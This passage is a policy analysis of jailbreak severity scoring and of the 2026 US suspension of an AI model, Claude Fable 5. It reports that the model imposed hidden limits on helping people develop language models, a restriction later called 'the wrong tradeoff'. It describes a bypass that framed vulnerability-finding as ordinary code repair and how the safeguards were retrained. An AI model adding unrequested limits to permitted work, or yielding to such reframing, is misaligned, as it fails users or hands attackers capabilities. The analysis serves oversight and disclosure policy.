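The best argument for a moving baseline is that it suits the decision a developer or regulator usually faces, which is whether to withdraw a particular model. Withdrawing it does little good if attackers can immediately get the same help elsewhere. But someone also has to track the total help available to attackers, which a moving baseline doesn't measure. Developers could therefore report a second score against a fixed baseline, such as the tools available on 1 January 2026. A low score on the moving baseline and a high one on the fixed baseline would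 be a good reason to strengthen hospitals' and power companies' defences rather than withdraw the model.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, called the choice of baseline an open question in *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) and said common practices across companies might help.

### Who does the scoring?

A developer that scores its own jailbreaks has an interest in low scores. The rule against lowering a level doesn't prevent the developer from scoring too low, because the developer also does the initial calculation. The judgement of capability gain is especially important because, under the stop rule, a zero there decides the result regardless of the scores on the other axes. In Anthropic's own tests, weaker models could do everything in Amazon's report on Fable 5, which would make that bypass CJS-0.

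FAR.AI has tested many developers' models before release and knows their staff, yet Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that developers still dispute the severity of its findings and decide alone when to update their safeguards. Anthropic's work with its Glasswing partners helps a little, but several of those partners also sell AI models and would benefit from lenient rules. The newsletter Resilient Cyber calls for an independent body to own the scale and favours OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of common software risks. OWASP is developing a broader system called AIVSS, which had reached version 0.8 by July. The newsletter's author is a founding member of AIVSS, so the preference isn't neutral, but the argument for independence doesn't depend on which body is chosen.

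CNAS would have two government agencies, CAISI and the National Security Agency, reproduce each reported jailbreak, test variants of it on models from across the industry and then grade its severity. This would deal with the developer's conflict of interest, and the agencies could see classified information about what attackers can already do. They would still need the developer's help to test models without safeguards, and the process might be too slow for the hundreds of minor jailbreaks that people post online. The agencies could grade only the jailbreaks that either the finder or the developer rates as high-severity.

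Even when developers score jailbreaks of their own models, a severity scale is better than none if they publish the score for each axis and the models they used for comparison. The researcher who found the jailbreak can then publish a competing score. Disagreements over individual axes are easier to resolve than disagreements over whether a jailbreak is "serious". If the two sides agree on three axes but differ on capability gain, they can run the same tasks on a weaker model to find out who is right.

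### When one number hides the danger

A total score can hide an extreme value on one axis. In the simplified version with four points per axis, suppose a jailbreak produces an expert-level attack on one phone system, needs skilled prompting and is known only to its finder. It might score 4 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 5. A popular prompt that gives mediocre help with several tasks might score 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10. The popular prompt may well cause more harm on average, but the lower-scoring jailbreak becomes the emergency if its finder sells the phone attack to a hostile government.

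Anthropic addresses this by letting a reviewer raise the level for an exceptionally severe output. This would work in the phone case if the reviewer chose to do it, but the developer again makes that choice. An automatic minimum would be more reliable. For example, any jailbreak with the top score for capability gain could be rated at least CJS-3, whatever its other scores. Some jailbreaks would then get more attention than they need, but this is a minor drawback if expert-level jailbreaks are rare.

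For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that someone is using to cripple a power grid, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary protections as soon as it has confirmed the severity. It is also setting up a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. It has made no comparable promise for the middle levels of the severity scale, where most disputes about urgency are likely to arise.

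### Developments since July

The Frontier Model Forum's proposal for a CVSS-style rating, reported on 10 November 2026, grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*). These criteria closely match three of the four axes in Anthropic's draft, so the main developers seem to be converging on what to measure. A scale from an industry body is less open to the charge that one company wrote the rules for itself, though the body's members would still be grading their own models. The scale is still a proposal, and a shared scale will help governments compare jailbreaks only once several developers publish scores for real cases.

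## How outside findings change safeguards and release decisions

A severity score helps a developer decide how urgently to act on an outsider's report, but someone still has to fix the problem. Anthropic's posts about Claude Fable 5 describe most of the steps from report to fix. Fable 5 was also the first model that the US government forced off the market, after Amazon's researchers found a way past its safeguards.

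### From report to repair

A report can get lost at any of seven stages.

| Stage | What the developer does | How a report gets lost |
|---|---|---|
| Receipt | Passes the report to staff who can judge it | It arrives through a form that excludes jailbreaks |
| Reproduction | Runs the prompt on the same version of the model | The jailbreak works only occasionally, or the version has changed |
| Scoring | Estimates how much harm the jailbreak could do | The developer sees no capability gain and closes the case |
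| Temporary block | Adds a crude filter or restricts access | The score is too low to justify one |
| Retraining | Teaches a classifier to recognise the technique | The new classifier would block too many harmless requests |
| Retesting | Tries the original prompt and variants of it | Staff test only the original wording |
| Notice | Tells the finder, users and other developers | The finder hears only that the case is "resolved" |

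If one report in ten dropped out at each of the seven stages, about 48% (0.9<sup>7</sup>) would reach the end. Developers could show where reports drop out by publishing how many pass each stage.

Staff may fail to reproduce a working jailbreak by chance. If it works 20% of the time and they try it five times, there is a 33% chance that every attempt fails. Finders may also report answers that Fable 5 didn't write, because when a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, a less capable Claude model answers instead. This could explain why Anthropic concluded that some examples posted by the jailbreaker Pliny the Liberator came from another model (SecurityWeek, *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*).

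Anthropic promises immediate temporary protections only for the most severe jailbreaks. Others can keep working while the company retrains a classifier, which may take weeks.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes one such retraining, meant to reduce false positives. Anthropic had launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked, because the alternative was to delay the whole release by weeks or months. Staff then rewrote the classifier's rules to spell out the allowed harmless uses in more detail, and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. They used the revised rules to create new training data, retrained the classifier, and checked that it still generally blocked harmful and dual-use research. These changes produced the 85% cut in biology blocks.

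A developer can follow the same steps to block a newly reported jailbreak. In both cases, moving the boundary to fix one kind of error tends to cause more of the other. Anthropic published how far false positives fell but not how many harmful requests now get through, so outsiders can't judge whether the trade-off was good.

Outside criticism can also change a safeguard that nobody has broken. Fable 5 launched with hidden limits on helping people develop advanced language models. Fortune (2026) reported that after users objected, Anthropic agreed to make the limits visible and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff".

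### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. On the same day it gave a few trusted partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), its own staff, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before launch, and none had found a universal jailbreak.

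Amazon's researchers then got the model to point out software flaws by presenting the task as ordinary code repair. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding during a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did that day. Jassy also said he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading model. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

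| Date (US Eastern time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 11 June | Jassy tells Bessent about the bypass |
| 12 June, 1 pm | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw both models, according to a source at the company |
| 12 June, 5:21 pm | Anthropic receives the export-control order |
| 12 June, 9:59 pm | Fable 5 stops answering a programmer who has been checking every minute |
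| 15 June | Anthropic's technical staff meet officials in Washington |
| 26 June | The Commerce Department lets selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The department lifts the remaining controls on Fable 5 |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

The programmer was Willison (2026), who was writing in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, a blog post that has the same title as Anthropic's.

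The order came as a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, and required Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign national, anywhere in the world, use either model. In it, Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NewsTimes (2026). Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the letter as an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular export.

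Under US export rules, giving technology to a foreigner inside the country also counts as an export, so the order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Lutnick seems to have intended this. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told him the company couldn't keep the model available under the order, Lutnick replied, "That's the point", according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by Mowshowitz in *The Once And Future Fable #3*.

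Accounts differ on whether the order was triggered by Amazon's report or by Pliny's public claim to have broken Fable 5 shortly after its launch. The evidence for Amazon's report is much better. Anthropic says the order came after the government learned of the report, and what officials told reporters also points to Amazon. SecurityWeek covered Pliny's claim without connecting it to the order, though the claim may have added to an impression that the safeguards were weak.

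Officials may have had other reasons. Albergotti (2026) reported in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* that they acted partly because they suspected a China-linked group had used Mythos. Anthropic replied that nobody had raised this in the talks about the jailbreak. Herrera and Nolan, citing The Washington Post, add that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. The case is therefore weak evidence that a narrow jailbreak alone can get a model withdrawn.

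### Did Anthropic refuse to act?

David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that officials had asked Amodei to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. He argued that a way to operate a cyberweapon is serious by definition, and that a company known for safety had prioritized keeping its product online (Tom's Hardware, *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that other officials had told Politico that export controls were a last resort after hours of asking Anthropic to work with them.

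Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that a source close to Anthropic denied the company had refused to resolve the issue. Another source at the company said the 1 pm call included no details of the threat. The officials said talks had been going on since early that morning.

Both sides may be describing the same conversations fairly. Citing Politico, Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Amodei resisted requests to take Fable 5 off the market voluntarily. But a developer can't retrain and test a classifier in 90 minutes. The only quick options were a crude filter or a shutdown, and Anthropic thought the finding was too minor to justify a shutdown. Officials who thought the finding was serious would naturally have taken that argument as a refusal.

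The two sides also disagree about whether the government had agreed to the launch. Anthropic told Axios that it had explicit approval. Two days earlier, a source close to the company had said only that Anthropic notified the government several times and that the government did not object. An official who says nothing about a launch may not realise that the company will take silence as consent.

Mowshowitz considers the order unjustified but still thinks Anthropic should have taken the model down first and argued afterwards, because a future warning may be better founded. That is a good argument for a short suspension but a poor one for an open-ended suspension, which would let a rival remove a competitor's product by persuading one official. A suspension that ended after a few days unless the government produced evidence would allow a fast response without letting one phone call keep a model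 offline indefinitely.

### Was it a jailbreak?

Anthropic asked Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and helped create the Pentagon's first bug bounty, to review Amazon's report. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that she appears to be the only outside expert to have read the report. She concludes that the researchers got the model to find flaws, fix them and test the fixes, as defenders do every day. She told reporters that this wasn't a jailbreak, and Ma (2026) used her view as the headline, *‘It’s not a jailbreak’*.

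Moussouris is persuasive about the harm but less so about the term "jailbreak". Fable 5 refused the researchers' direct request but gave similar information in response to a different one. That is a jailbreak in the usual sense, though a minor one, as Anthropic also says.

Kahn (2026) reports in *‘Fix this code’* that about 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They argued that Anthropic's models were very good, but not uniquely so, at finding flaws and writing exploits. Their experience gives their view a lot of weight on that general question, but Moussouris says the colleagues who signed with her had not read Amazon's report.

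The letter understates the officials' case. On 12 June Anthropic described the finding as a small number of known, minor vulnerabilities. On 30 June it added that the model had once produced code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's list of Fable 5's safeguards, published after the model returned, puts exploit development in a category that the classifiers should block. Moussouris describes the researchers' output as scripts for testing patches, but a script that proves a patch works may have to attempt the attack, so the same code can be both a routine test and something Anthropic says it intends to block.

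A senior official told Politico that the NSA had verified Amazon's findings, according to We Got This Covered. The verification supports the claim that the technique worked, which Anthropic doesn't dispute, but doesn't show that it gave attackers anything new. Anthropic's tests suggest that it didn't, since even its small Haiku model could write the same demonstration code.

However, a technique that unlocked routine work in Amazon's tests might unlock something worse if others used it. Mowshowitz compares this worry to finding a bear outside its cage, which is alarming even if it has only eaten some flowers. He suggests a good test, which uses real, unpatched software containing a flaw that Mythos can exploit but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 can't. Testers who don't know where the flaw is would try to exploit it using Fable 5 and Amazon's technique, while others tried with the weaker models.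 Anthropic's published comparison covers only the tasks in Amazon's report, so it can't show whether the technique unlocks anything worse.

The government may already have better evidence. Anthropic says that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, it is hard to see why the old ones justified a worldwide shutdown. But this is Anthropic's summary of CAISI's view, and the department could clear this up by publishing CAISI's results with the technical details removed.

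### What the repair cost

Anthropic's new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* gives the figure as 99.9%, but Anthropic's own wording supports only the lower figure. Over 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 63% if the classifier blocks 99% of them and about 10% if it blocks 99.9%.

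The new classifier also interrupts routine coding and debugging more often, though Anthropic hasn't said how much more. If programmers sent Fable 5 a million harmless requests a day and the share blocked rose from 1% to 1.5%, the classifier would interrupt 5,000 more requests a day. Most of those programmers would still get an answer, because Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8.

This arrangement makes false positives less disruptive, but it also makes the repair less useful. Opus 4.8 could find the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5 in Amazon's report, so someone who tries the technique today may get much the same help from Opus 4.8, unless that model's safeguards block the request. The repair probably did little to protect the public from the behaviour Amazon reported. It may still help if the technique could have unlocked something only Fable 5 can do. It also helped persuade the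 government to lift the controls.

The shutdown hurt defenders more than the new classifier did. Companies that had been using Mythos 5 to secure their own software lost access for at least two weeks. The UK institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards, but according to Mowshowitz, an official told the New York Post that exempting Britain would be "completely illogical". Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised businesses to look for every internal tool that might call either model, since some tools switch to the newest model automatically.

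### What the case teaches people who find flaws

Telling the government got a fast response. It issued an order about a day after Jassy spoke to Treasury Secretary Bessent, while xAI took more than seven weeks to deal with the data leak in Grok. But few researchers have that kind of access. The case rewarded well-connected companies for going to the government without giving others a better way to report flaws.

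Amazon may not have chosen this route freely. An anonymous source told Mowshowitz that the White House had asked Amazon to test Fable 5, and IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* (2026) mentions a Politico source who suggested something similar. If so, Amazon could hardly have kept the result from the government. But Mowshowitz also quotes the journalist Hugo Lowell, who cited a White House official's comments to Wired and wrote that Amazon found the bypass because Fable 5 runs on Amazon's software and the company tests regularly. The Financial Times reported that Jassy had raised only broad concerns about advanced models.

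Amazon also gained little that anyone can see. It had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and sold access to the suspended model. Herrera and Nolan report that some Amazon employees joked that the company had "snitched". Amazon is still working with Anthropic and is now helping it write the severity scale.

**Some researchers may now keep quiet about the flaws they find.** A security engineer who depends on Fable 5 and finds a minor bypass now has to consider that reporting it could cause everyone to lose access to the model. Even a report sent only to Anthropic may reach the government, because the company has promised to tell the government about significant jailbreaks. The engineer might reasonably decide to keep using the bypass and say nothing. However, nobody appears to have punished Amazon's researchers. Nobody has measured whether people now report fewer flaws, so this effect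 is a plausible guess.

Independent reviewers have a clearer reason to be cautious. After Moussouris defended the model, a source familiar with the administration's thinking complained to Axios that Anthropic had enlisted someone the administration saw as a "radical Democrat". Experts who expect attacks on their politics may decline to review the next disputed finding, which would leave officials to rely on the developer and the company that reported the finding.

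A finder can reduce the risk of an overreaction by stating at the top of the report what weaker models can do. According to Moussouris, Amazon's researchers also ran their tests on a version of Opus, which gave them this comparison. It is unclear whether the comparison reached the officials who made the decision. Such details are easily lost when executives pass on a technical finding by phone.

### Anthropic's commitments to the government

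The Commerce Department began to relax the controls on 26 June. Its letter cited "significant progress" and said Anthropic had committed to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases, without giving details, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic published four commitments of its own on 30 June:

- It will give the government early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards.
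- It will investigate significant jailbreaks quickly, notify the government and share the new safeguards for independent testing.
- It will provide staff and computing power for joint research.
- It will help develop a shared, voluntary standard for all advanced AI developers.

Early access could catch some flaws before millions of people depend on a model. It might not have prevented the June dispute, because the government had already helped test Fable 5 before launch. The promise to share information is more relevant to that dispute, since officials would hear about a jailbreak from the developer as well as from a rival.

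But Anthropic sets no deadline for notifying the government and doesn't define "significant". It also doesn't promise to withdraw a model on request, or explain what happens if the two sides disagree about severity. Anthropic would probably give Amazon's finding the lowest score on its own scale, so under these commitments it might not have had to report it. The simplest improvement would be to notify the government whenever the finder and the developer score a jailbreak very differently.

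### Who has to act on a finding?

Most existing reporting duties apply only after harm has occurred. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. These include deaths or injuries from stolen model weights and actual harm from a catastrophic risk. The European Union's AI Act requires reports of "serious incidents", such as a death or a major disruption of infrastructure, and the EU Code of Practice sets reporting deadlines for companies that sign it.

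| Rule | Deadline for reporting | Would it have covered Amazon's finding? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No, because nobody was harmed |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | Probably not, for the same reason |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | No, because nobody was harmed |
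| Anthropic's promise to the US government | "Quickly" | Only if Anthropic considered it significant |

A universal jailbreak for biological weapons could therefore go unreported under the incident rules until someone used it, which would be too late to prevent the harm. Lawmakers could require reports of any universal jailbreak that unlocks help with weapons, even if no one has been harmed. The rule should exclude minor jailbreaks, since regulators would otherwise receive hundreds of reports about rude or harmless answers.

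Developers' own safety policies partly fill the gap. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation, so a company that writes a repair deadline into its framework takes on a legal duty to meet it. But a company can avoid that duty by leaving the deadline out. The EU Code goes a little further, because signatories must update their risk assessment if new evidence seriously undermines it. A universal jailbreak could be such evidence.

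President Trump's *Executive Order 14409* of 2 June 2026 (Federal Register, 2026) required the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse for AI and cybersecurity, which the government launched in July as GOLD EAGLE. Steptoe describes its job as coordinating the search for software vulnerabilities and checking those found. If an AI model discovers a flaw in a bank's software, GOLD EAGLE could help get it patched, but it has no clear duty to deal with a jailbreak of the model itself. K&L Gates (2026) noted that companies take part voluntarily and that the main legal protections for sharing information with the clearinghouse were authorised only until 30 September 2026.

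The same order sets up a voluntary process for developers to give the government a model up to 30 days before release. According to Alston & Bird, the order expressly does not authorize the government to require licences for developing or distributing models. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used older export-control powers to require a licence for Fable 5.

Those powers may not extend that far. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground", because Congress had not written the laws for models that people use over the internet. An essay in the Harvard Law Review points out that the department targeted the models, while users receive only their answers, and that the export bureau has previously said that potential access to technology alone doesn't count as releasing it. Members of Congress also questioned the new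 use of export law in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Anthropic complied and the department lifted the controls within weeks, so the dispute ended without a court ruling.

Developers still can't easily ignore the voluntary process, because an official can respond by shutting down their main product. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they don't follow the process. He also said that such letters don't need the sign-off from other departments that a licence application normally does. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration under George W. Bush, criticised this approach as "ad hoc, transactional policymaking", CyberScoop reported.

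Congress could replace it with a power that has clear limits. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would set the strictest pre-launch rules of the three by requiring approval for every advanced model.

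Any of these powers could still lead to another dispute like the one over Fable 5 unless the law specifies what evidence the government needs. A good rule would let officials suspend a model for a few days on a credible warning. To keep it offline longer, they would have to show that the jailbreak gives attackers something they can't get from other available models, and the developer could challenge the result before a judge. The government could keep the prompt secret but would have to publish its reasons. Anthropic says it supports a transparent legal process for blocking unsafe models. Kessler told the committee that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".
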